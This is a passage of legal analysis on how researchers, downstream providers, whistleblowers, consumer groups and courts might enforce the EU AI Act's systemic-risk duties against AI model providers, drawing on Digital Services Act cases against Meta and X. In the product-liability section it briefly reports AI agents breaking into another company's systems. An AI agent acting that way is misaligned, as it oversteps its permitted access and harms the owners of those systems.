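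Anyone in the EU can ask the Commission for a document under the EU's access to documents law. Someone requested a risk assessment that the social media platform X had written under the Digital Services Act. The Commission refused, arguing that disclosure could undermine its investigation of X and harm the company's commercial interests, according to MLex's *Refusal of access to X risk report under EU digital law* (2026).

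The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates poor administration by EU institutions. She found that the Commission should have examined the social media risk report it withheld instead of relying on general arguments. The Commission did not follow her recommendation, as The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman blasts EU executive for withholding key social media risk report* reported.

The association would have a weaker case than the person who wanted X's report. Anjinho relied partly on the Digital Services Act's requirement that platforms eventually publish their risk assessments, and Article 55 of the AI Act contains no similar duty. The AI Act's confidentiality rules also protect trade secrets, investigations and public security. A description of how a model performed on biological weapons tests could raise concerns about all three.

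If the Commission refused, the association could at least challenge the decision in the General Court, because the decision would be addressed to the association. But winning would only get it a document and would not make the Commission investigate, and the company might have replaced the model by then.

### The public complaints tool

Article 85, in the amended text published by Osborne Clarke, allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement of the Act to complain to "the relevant market surveillance authority". The authority must take the complaint into account.

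The right to complain seems to cover the whole Act, but no authority is clearly responsible for receiving a complaint about a model. National authorities cannot enforce Article 55, and the AI Office acts as a market surveillance authority only for certain AI systems, such as a model provider's own chatbot.

In line with this division, the European Commission tells people not to use its online Article 85 complaint tool for infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which include the systemic-risk duties. Complainants must identify themselves, describe the alleged infringement in detail and name the country where it happened.

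The association could use the tool if the company's chatbot broke a rule on AI systems, for example by producing sexual images of real people without their consent. It could not use the tool to complain about a missing biological evaluation.

Anyone can also write to the AI Office. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a person who writes to an EU institution in one of the treaty languages must get an answer in the same language, though an acknowledgement would probably count as an answer. The AI Office can investigate on its own initiative, so a convincing letter might be enough to start an inquiry.

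The Act's preamble suggests that lawmakers deliberately gave the public no right to complain. The European Commission's *Recital 162* says that the AI Office should be able to investigate on its own initiative or at the request of national authorities, and that downstream providers should be able to complain, but it mentions no one else.

### Whether a chatbot would make the association a downstream provider

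Downstream providers can complain about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The Act's definition of the term is not limited to software companies and covers any provider of an AI system that integrates an AI model, including a model that someone else supplies under a contract.

Suppose the association builds a chatbot to help its staff answer questions from laboratories. The chatbot runs under the association's name and sends each question to the company's model through a paid API. The chatbot is an AI system that integrates a model under a contract, so the remaining question is whether the association is the chatbot's "provider".

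A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Placing a system on the market involves commercial activity, and a non-profit association might not engage in any. But the association could still put a system into service, which does not involve commercial activity and includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". It would therefore probably qualify as a provider, even if it did not charge for the system.

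To qualify, the association would need to build a chatbot with some ordinary use. One built only to test the model's dangers might not count, because the Act excludes systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Using the company's own chatbot would not be enough, because that would only make the association a deployer, the Act's term for someone who uses an AI system in their work.

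The chatbot should also run on the model the association wants to complain about. Article 89(2) does not clearly require this, but doing so would avoid a dispute about whether someone who uses one company's model can complain about another's.

Article 89(2) does not require the infringement to have harmed the complainant or its product. The Commission might still invoke EU law's general principle against abusing rights if the association launched its chatbot the week before complaining or if nobody used it. That objection would be much weaker if staff had relied on the chatbot for months.

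The complaint must give the model provider's point of contact, the relevant facts, the provisions concerned and the reasons for suspecting an infringement. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) also asks complainants to explain why they qualify. It encourages supporting evidence but does not require proof, so the association could send its test results and a comparison of the company's published evaluations with other companies' methods.

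After that, the association might hear little. The Commission gives each complaint a reference number and says it will examine the information. It promises to tell complainants if a complaint is ineligible or outside the AI Office's remit, but doesn't promise a decision on the substance or set a deadline. If the Commission expressly rejected the complaint, the association could cite the competition case *Automec* to demand proper reasons, though no court has yet decided whether that argument works under the AI Act.

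The channel may not produce many complaints about systemic risks. Downstream providers cannot complain anonymously. According to *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, by the marketing trade publication PPC Land, the Commission keeps personal data from a complaint for ten years after closing the file, and the accused provider can see the file when defending itself. PPC Land expects this to affect how often companies use the channel.

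A company that depends on a model has to weigh a complaint against its relationship with the supplier. It may still complain if technical documentation it needs for its own product is missing. It has much less to gain from reporting a poor evaluation of biological risks, since its customers may never notice the problem.

### Experts and national authorities

The association could instead send its research to the scientific panel, the group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. Under Article 90, the panel may issue a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for classification as a systemic-risk model.

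The association suspects that the company did not evaluate the model properly, but these grounds require the panel to have reason to suspect an actual risk. A proper evaluation would be the best way to find out whether there is one. The association would probably have to show that the model could do something dangerous, and could use the lack of a proper evaluation only as supporting evidence.

The panel can get evidence that the association cannot. The Commission may demand information from the provider if the panel makes a well-supported request. Panel members can also carry out evaluations for the Commission.

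However, an alert does not oblige the AI Office to act, because the Commission "may" use its powers after informing the AI Board but does not have to. The panel also has no duty to take up the association's research, and if it declines to give advice, the association has no decision it could challenge.

A national authority might help if the association could link the model to an AI system that the authority supervises. For example, another company might sell software that uses the same model to plan laboratory experiments. The association could complain to the authority about that software under Article 85, and the authority could ask the Commission to use its powers over the model.

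Article 88(2) allows such requests only where they are necessary and proportionate to help the authority with its own tasks. An authority investigating the software might need information about the model's safeguards, but one that simply agreed with the association about biological weapons would have trouble meeting this condition.

When national authorities ask about an AI system that the AI Office supervises, such as the model provider's own chatbot, the Act requires the Office to say within four months whether it intends to use its powers, or explain why not. Article 88(2) sets no such deadline for requests about models. Urgency is hard to accept as a reason for this difference, since a dangerous model could affect every product built on it.

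If the national authority ignored the association, national law might let the association sue. Even a successful lawsuit could only make the authority handle the complaint properly, not make the AI Office investigate the model.

### Insiders at the company

The people who worked on a company's model evaluation are the most likely to know how it was done, and they can report to the AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. The tool accepts anonymous reports and lets the AI Office ask follow-up questions without learning who sent them. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, the subjects the tool covers include breaches of the general-purpose model duties.

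The AI Office's whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider. These include employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) adds suppliers. AIWI, which supports people who report problems at AI companies, gave the AI Office limited advice on the tool's policies.

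The association could not become an insider by buying a share in the company. On AIWI's reading, an insider must have obtained the information in a professional context, and the association's information comes from its own tests. But if the company had hired one of the association's members to test the model before release, that member might be able to report what happened.

The AI Office makes firmer commitments to whistleblowers than to downstream providers. According to Pingen, it confirms receipt of a whistleblower's report within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case. It then gives feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. Whistleblowers can expect this feedback even if they report anonymously, but a downstream provider that complains under its own name may not hear what the Office did.

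Article 87 applies the EU's Whistleblower Directive to reports about infringements of the AI Act, and since August 2026 this has included protection against retaliation. Whistleblowers are protected even if their information turns out to be wrong, provided they had reasonable grounds to believe it was true. The protection depends on having a contract under EU law, AIWI notes, so many employees of AI companies would still lack it. An engineer in California could use the reporting tool but would have to rely mainly on anonymity.

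AIWI called the confidentiality arrangements promising but said it could not verify how well they worked in practice. At a small company, a detailed report might reveal its author to colleagues even if the AI Office never did, because only a few people may have known about, for example, a cancelled test.

### A complaint to the European Ombudsman

If the AI Office ignored the association's letter, the association could complain to the Ombudsman about the Commission. It would first have to try to resolve the matter with the Commission, and would have to complain within two years of learning the facts, according to The Brussels Times' *European Ombudsman at a crossroads*. The Ombudsman cannot investigate a matter that is before a court.

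The association would need little technical evidence at this stage because the question would be how the Commission had handled its letter. Anjinho could ask why nobody had replied, or why a reply did not address the main point. She could not investigate the AI company or decide whether its evaluation was adequate.

She has already looked into how the Commission oversees the general-purpose AI rules. *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had complained to her about the Code of Practice. The Act requires model providers to document energy consumption, but he argued that the Code unlawfully excused them from doing so when data was missing.

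Lagodinsky had first raised the problem with the Commission. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). Anjinho opened an inquiry on 19 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). She asked the Commission to explain its position and address the specific point about energy.

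On 8 October the Ombudswoman closed an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy consumption, apparently the one that followed Lagodinsky's complaint almost a year earlier. The title of the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026) indicates a mild outcome, since the Commission could lawfully ignore her encouragement.

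The inquiry did make the Commission explain itself to an outsider, which none of the other channels guarantees. Lagodinsky could show the problem without confidential information because it was a conflict between two published texts. The association would find it harder to show that the Commission had mishandled a warning about a model, because the relevant documents would be secret.

On 3 December the Ombudsman began a broader inquiry into how the Commission handles infringement complaints (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman opens own-initiative inquiry into Commission’s handling of infringement complaints*, 2026). Infringement complaints are usually about member states, like the one over Derrybrien, so the inquiry may not cover complaints about AI companies. Any recommendations on deadlines or giving reasons could still help people who write to the AI Office.

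### Whether anyone has used these channels

It is unclear whether the AI Office has received a downstream complaint or a qualified alert about a systemic-risk model. The Commission treats complaints as confidential, and Articles 89 and 90 do not require it to publish complaints or alerts. Mondaq's account of the first information requests does not mention a complaint or alert as a reason for them. Lagodinsky's public complaint was about the Commission's approach to the Code, not a particular model.

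Complainants can announce their own complaints, as campaign groups often do. But downstream providers have commercial reasons to stay quiet and whistleblowers have personal ones, so the public may hear about their complaints only if the AI Office later mentions them in a decision.

### Should the public have a right to complain?

*Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), by the legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, criticised the Commission's original proposal for giving people affected by AI systems no right to complain to a regulator. Article 85 of the final Act added that right, but the Commission's tool does not extend it to model providers' duties. In their open letter of November 2026, the AI policy groups focused on what the AI Office itself should do.

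There are reasonable arguments for not letting the public complain. Judging an evaluation takes expertise, and someone who has only read about a model in a newspaper can rarely tell the AI Office anything new. The scientific panel can filter out weak claims before they take up the Office's time.

The current rules do not select complainants for their expertise, so they are poorly suited to producing informed complaints, if that was lawmakers' aim. An advertising company that provides a copywriting assistant may complain that a model provider neglected biological risks, while a research institute with leading experts on those risks may complain only if it also provides an AI system built on a model.

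Another worry is that the AI Office might have to reveal what a model could do, or which safeguard had stopped it from helping, to explain why it rejected a complaint. That could assist someone who wanted to misuse the model. But the Office could give less detailed reasons, as it will have to when it updates national authorities about its investigations without disclosing confidential information.

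The staffing problem is harder to solve. Systemic risks could affect everyone in the EU, so a campaign could send the AI Office thousands of complaints about one model. Each reply would take time that staff could have spent testing models. Even if the Office rejected most of them quickly, some complainants would challenge the rejections in court.

Rights like those in *Automec* would be a partial answer, because they leave the Commission free to set priorities. Lawmakers could also allow only organisations with relevant expertise to complain, or require a minimum number of supporters, as the rules on internal review of environmental decisions do for members of the public. The AI Office could answer identical complaints together.

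A modest version would give such organisations the four-month rule that national authorities already have for AI systems. The AI Office could still decline to investigate, but would have to give its reasons. The biologists would then learn whether the Office had examined the company's evaluation and found it adequate, or had decided to work on something else.

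## Lawsuits against model providers in national courts

The biologists' association could also bypass the AI Office and sue the company in a national court. The AI Act does not say whether such a lawsuit is possible. The closest precedents come from the Digital Services Act (DSA), which gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce some duties of the largest platforms, much as the AI Act does for AI models. Claimants in Amsterdam and Berlin still persuaded judges to enforce two of those duties.

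### The Facebook and Instagram feeds

Facebook and Instagram normally choose posts by profiling users, which means using data about their past behaviour to predict what will interest them. Article 38 of the DSA requires the largest platforms to offer an alternative without profiling, such as a chronological feed. Under Article 27(3), users must be able to find and change this setting easily.

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, argued that Meta hid the chronological feed and switched users back to the one based on profiling whenever they reopened the app. In April 2025 the group complained to the Irish regulator with other European groups, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. On 8 September it sued Meta in Amsterdam, seven weeks before a Dutch parliamentary election.

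Bits of Freedom explained its standing in an extract from its claim, *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025). Article 3:305a of the Dutch Civil Code lets a foundation sue to protect interests that many people share, in this case those of all Dutch users of the two platforms. Bits of Freedom sought orders rather than damages and had no commercial aim, so it could rely on lighter admission rules. It did not have to show that Meta had harmed the foundation itself.

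The district court ruled largely in favour of Bits of Freedom on 2 October. It reasoned that users choose a feed deliberately, so opening another part of the app cannot count as a decision to reverse that choice. It ordered Meta's Irish subsidiary, within two weeks, to preserve each user's choice and make the option easier to find. After that, Meta would owe Bits of Freedom, rather than the state, €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026).

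Meta had argued that any order should end with the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) points out that the two arguments together suggest Meta did not intend to comply at all. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta made the changes on 6 January 2026, although about 4 per cent of users had to wait until at least mid-March.

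The lawsuit came too late for the election, but it led to changes on the platforms within about three months of the judgment. The Commission had opened DSA proceedings against Meta over other matters in April 2024, but Fabbri found that the Commission had still done little about these settings.

Before the appeal hearing, Meta dropped its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA, saying it would contest that finding in ordinary proceedings. The appeal was mainly about urgency and the size of the penalty. On 10 March 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, which Meta would reach after 100 days. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court.

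### Data from X for election researchers

Democracy Reporting International (DRI) is a non-profit organisation in Berlin that studies elections. Article 40(12) of the DSA requires the largest platforms to give qualifying researchers access to publicly available data for research into systemic risks, which under the DSA include threats to elections. DRI asked X for such data, and X refused in November 2024.

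DRI applied again in January 2025, this time only for research on the German election of 23 February. It went to court on 4 February, before X had decided. Two days later the court ordered X to give DRI and one of its researchers access until 25 February.

X objected, and after a hearing in May the court revoked the order and made the applicants pay the costs (Berlin Regional Court II, *Democracy Reporting International gGmbH against X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2025). It held that the case had not been urgent enough for an injunction, because almost ten weeks had passed between X's refusal and the lawsuit. Claimants who wait after learning of a breach weaken their claim to urgency. The court did not decide whether DRI was entitled to the data.

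DRI sued sooner the next time, five days after X refused on 12 December 2025 to give it data on the Hungarian election of April 2026. The regional court held that it had no jurisdiction over X's Irish company. On 17 February 2026 the Berlin Court of Appeal (2026) disagreed and ordered X to provide access until 30 June. The order set no quota on the data, according to DRI's side in Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering's *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (2026).

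The appeal court read Article 40(12) as giving researchers, whether individuals or organisations, their own right to the data, so DRI had standing. X objected that DRI was an activist organisation, but the court held that an organisation with political aims can still do research.

DRI also asked the court to threaten X with a fine of up to €250,000. The court refused because German procedure does not allow an advance threat when the order requires something only the defendant can do. If X had disobeyed, DRI would have had to make a further application for a penalty.

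The jurisdiction ruling matters because many technology companies run their European business from Ireland. Holznagel (2025), a judge at the same appeal court, noted after DRI's first order that users often have to sue platforms in Ireland. The Berlin judges relied on an EU rule that lets people sue an EU-based defendant over a wrongful act in the place where the damage occurs. If a model provider is an American company with no EU base, each country's own rules decide whether its courts can hear the case.

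### Representative actions by consumer groups

Article 55 of the AI Act does not give researchers or anyone else a right to demand anything from a provider. But Article 110 adds the whole Act to the laws that consumer groups can enforce under the Representative Actions Directive (2020/1828) (European Commission, *Article 110*). The DSA has a matching provision, Article 90. Two members of the Dutch government told parliament that it makes collective actions possible (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Kathmann*, 2025).

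The directive lets "qualified entities" sue businesses over breaches that harm or may harm the collective interests of consumers. Member states designate these entities, most of which are consumer organisations. To sue in another member state, an organisation must be an independent non-profit with a legitimate interest in protecting consumers and at least a year of public work on their behalf. An annotated online version of the DSA, *Article 90*, also mentions digital rights groups that meet the criteria.

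A qualified entity can ask for an injunction that stops or prohibits a practice, if necessary while the case is pending. To get an injunction, it does not have to prove that any consumer suffered a loss or that the business acted intentionally or negligently, whereas the AI Office must prove intent or negligence to impose a fine. The entity can also seek redress for consumers, such as compensation or a refund.

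In principle, a national court could order a provider to stop offering a model in that country until the provider had evaluated it properly. But it is difficult to show that the missing evaluation may harm people as consumers.

The easiest case would probably concern manipulation, which the Code of Practice treats as a systemic risk. If a provider never checked whether its model could manipulate people on a large scale, the first victims would include users of chatbots built on that model, many of whom are consumers.

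A provider would argue that preventing biological weapons is a matter of public security, not consumer protection, because such a weapon would harm people whether or not they had used the model. The consumer group could reply that the directive also covers product safety laws, which protect bystanders as well as buyers. It could add that Article 110 adds the entire AI Act to the directive's list, with no exception for model providers. This last argument is weaker, because lawmakers may have been thinking of other parts of the Act, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

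The biologists' association would probably not qualify, so it would have to persuade a consumer organisation to sue. It might have a better chance under national rules like the Dutch ones, which let Bits of Freedom sue as a digital rights group. But the association would still need to show that a civil court could enforce Article 55.

Proof would also be harder than in the Dutch case. Any user could see that Instagram had reset a feed, but the evidence of a poor model evaluation is usually in documents the provider keeps secret. Under the directive, though, a qualified entity that has presented the evidence reasonably available to it can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose more. A judge might then see the model report even if the AI Office had never acted on it. The provider would ask the court to keep the report confidential.

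### Whether Article 55 supports a civil claim

Some EU regulations support civil lawsuits without mentioning them. In *Muñoz* (2002), a Spanish grape grower complained to British inspectors without success, then sued a British importer for selling grapes without the variety name that EU quality rules required. The Court of Justice held that a trader must be able to enforce such rules against a competitor in the civil courts, because private lawsuits supplement the authorities' work and discourage breaches that are hard to detect.

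Breaches of Article 55 are also hard to detect. But the grape rules were partly meant to protect fair competition, and the grower was losing business to wrongly labelled fruit. The closest equivalent would be a model provider that had paid for thorough safety tests and lost customers to a rival that had skipped them. Such a company could afford good lawyers and experts, though suing would also invite questions about its own tests.

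The association has no sales to lose, so it would have to argue that Article 55 protects particular people as well as society in general. The European Commission's *Commission Services considerations on the possible substantive amendments to the AILD* (2024) supports the opposite view, stating that the duties in Articles 53 and 55 work by "safeguarding societal interests rather than addressing individual harm". The paper does not bind any court, and Commission staff wrote it for negotiations on a different law.

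The Court of Justice has allowed individuals to claim compensation for breaches of some EU rules that protect the public, but not others. In 2022, in a case brought by a Paris resident who blamed pollution for his ill health, it held that EU air quality limits do not entitle individuals to damages from the state because they protect public health in general. In 2023, however, it held that EU rules on vehicle emissions also protect individual car buyers, so someone who bought a Mercedes with an illegal device that reduced its exhaust controls could claim compensation from the manufacturer.

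Article 55 looks more like the air quality limits. The car buyer's certificate, in which the manufacturer declared that the car complied with EU law, linked the manufacturer directly to the buyer. A model provider sends its assessment to the AI Office and makes no promise to the public about it. A company that paid for access to the model might have a contractual claim, but most people at risk have no contract with the provider.

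The Berlin Regional Court II drew a similar line in May 2025. It took the view that breaches of the DSA can support a damages claim under German tort law, partly because Article 54 of the DSA expressly provides for compensation. But it limited such claims to users of the service and to duties that the platform owes to users. The AI Act has no equivalent of Article 54. In the 2026 case, the Berlin Court of Appeal did not need to decide whether the DSA's data-access duty was a protective rule that supports a German tort claim.

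The provider would also argue that a civil court cannot enforce Article 55 because Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive enforcement powers. The platform cases are a good answer, because the DSA uses almost the same words about the duties in its Articles 38 and 40, and the courts in those cases enforced both. On this reading, "exclusive" keeps national regulators from enforcing these duties in the Commission's place but does not affect disputes between private parties.

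The DSA is clearer than the AI Act on this point because several of its provisions are written on the assumption that people will sue. Article 2(9) of the AI Act, in the text published by Osborne Clarke, leaves other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety unaffected. Under Recital 9, as quoted by Mishcon de Reya, people also keep their existing rights and remedies under EU law. These provisions preserve existing claims but do not create a new one for breaches of Article 55.

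The main obstacle is therefore probably showing that Article 55 protects the claimant, rather than the exclusive powers. A court might well reject that argument, but if it accepted it, it would have little reason to refuse a remedy.

It is unclear whether anyone has tried to enforce Article 55 of the AI Act in a national court. Claimants have sued model providers under other laws that give them rights of their own. In November 2025, for example, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German society that manages music rights, in a copyright case against OpenAI over song lyrics.

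### Compensation under the new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives injured people a claim of their own against a manufacturer. It expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, as Latham & Watkins explain in *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force* (2024). AI companies replace their models often, so this limit should soon matter less.

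The claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not negligence. According to the European Commission's *Commission Services analysis of the links* (2024), the maker of a general-purpose AI model is liable even when another company builds the model into its own product. One example is a smartphone whose AI system makes the battery explode.

Only people can claim, not companies, and they must have suffered one of these kinds of damage:

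- death or injury, including psychological harm;
- damage to property, unless they used it only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that they did not use for work.

Claimants who suffer harm covered by the directive can also claim the resulting financial losses. The directive does not cover discrimination, invasions of privacy or financial loss on its own. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *EU's New Rules Clarify AI Liability for Consumer Damages* explains that claimants no longer need to prove negligence. The article's examples of harm include a chatbot that leads a user to self-harm.

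Even if these rules had already applied when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, Hugging Face could not have used them because it is a company. A hobbyist might have had a claim if the agents had destroyed their personal files. But OpenAI could have replied that it had not yet placed the model on the market, which is a defence under the directive.

A breach of safety rules can make a defect much easier to prove. Under Article 10 of the directive, the court must presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements intended to protect against the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Once a product is shown to be defective, the court must also presume a causal link if the damage is typical of that kind of defect. The manufacturer can try to rebut either presumption. The presumption of causation would help with the problem the homeowner near Vienna airport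 faced.

It is uncertain whether Article 55 counts as such a safety requirement. A claimant could point out that systemic risks include risks to public health, and that the provider had a duty to mitigate them. The provider would cite the Commission staff's remark about societal interests. It might also argue that a duty to test a model is not a requirement for the model itself. This argument would be weaker for the duty to mitigate risks, since a model released without an adequate safeguard is physically different from one that has it.

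Even without the presumption, a claimant could use a missing evaluation as evidence that the model was less safe than people were entitled to expect. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented a plausible case. If the manufacturer refuses, courts must presume that the product was defective.

Suppose someone used a model's advice to spread a disease. The attacker's crime would not reduce the provider's liability if a defect in the model had also caused the harm. But the victims would have to show that the model had made a difference, which might be difficult if the attacker had also used textbooks and the internet.

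The larger weakness is that nobody can claim compensation until someone has been hurt. The prospect of paying compensation may encourage a provider to test more carefully, but a very large disaster could cost more than the company owns. The provider would pay nothing for harm beyond that amount, so liability gives it too little reason to prevent the worst outcomes.

### The AI Liability Directive

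In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people and companies bring claims under national law against anyone whose fault had contributed to harm from an AI system. It would have covered more kinds of damage than the product liability rules, so it could also have helped someone who lost money because an insurer's AI system discriminated against them. The Commission warned in the proposal that the complexity and opacity of AI could make it too difficult or expensive for victims to prove their case.

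In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Arenos Karsten (2025), in *Closing the Gap*, criticised the remaining rules for focusing on preventing harm and doing little to compensate people who are harmed.

The loss of the proposal mattered less for claims based on Article 55 than it might seem. Its rules on disclosing evidence covered only high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the AI Act. Its presumption about causation applied only if the defendant had breached a duty "directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred". The European Commission's staff paper left open whether Article 55 was such a duty, so claimants would have faced much the same argument as under the product liability rules.

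### The risk of conflicting rulings

Fabbri reports that Meta called its feeds a matter for European regulators and "not for courts in individual countries". AI providers could make the same objection, which has some merit. National courts also interpret the EIA Directive, but a judgment on a power station in Germany does not usually affect an airport in Italy. If a Portuguese court accepted an AI model's safety evaluation and an Austrian court rejected it, a company selling that model throughout the EU would have to satisfy the Austrian court or withdraw the model from Austria.

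Such differences already exist under the DSA. Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram have settings that users in other member states lack. Judges in the same city can also disagree. Berlin Regional Court II accepted jurisdiction over X in the first DRI case but denied it in the second, seven months after the hearing in the first.

The usual reply is that national courts can ask the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling, which settles the interpretation for the whole EU. The Dutch government made this point when a member of parliament asked whether regulators should enforce the DSA instead of judges. According to the Tweede Kamer document, the government disagreed with this idea. It said that public and private enforcement were both important, and that the Court of Justice had the last word on what the DSA meant.

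Referring questions to the EU Court of Justice works better in ordinary lawsuits than in urgent ones. When DRI sought data from X, X asked the Berlin Court of Appeal to refer the disputed questions. The court refused because the case was urgent and the parties could still bring full proceedings. A preliminary ruling usually takes more than a year, so a referral would have meant that DRI received its data long after the Hungarian election.

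Meta's appeal to the Dutch Supreme Court may not settle much either. Fabbri thinks it could set a significant precedent for Articles 27 and 38 across the EU. But Meta had narrowed its earlier appeal to the urgency of the case and the two-week deadline, so the judges may be able to rule without interpreting those articles.

A preliminary ruling also cannot remove every difference between national courts. The Court of Justice could explain what Article 55 means by a state-of-the-art evaluation, but national judges would still have to decide whether a given company had done one. Two courts could apply the same test, hear different experts and reach opposite results. This can happen in any area of law that relies on expert evidence, but the consequences are unusually large when one product serves the whole EU.

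The DSA forbids national courts to contradict a Commission decision on the same matter. They must also try to avoid conflict with a decision the Commission is considering, if necessary by pausing the case. The AI Act's rules on enforcement against model providers contain nothing similar, but in *Masterfoods* (2000) the Court of Justice reached much the same result in competition law without an express provision. An Austrian judge could therefore wait for the AI Office to finish investigating a model. The judge might have to ask whether an investigation is under way, since the Commission does not have to announce it.
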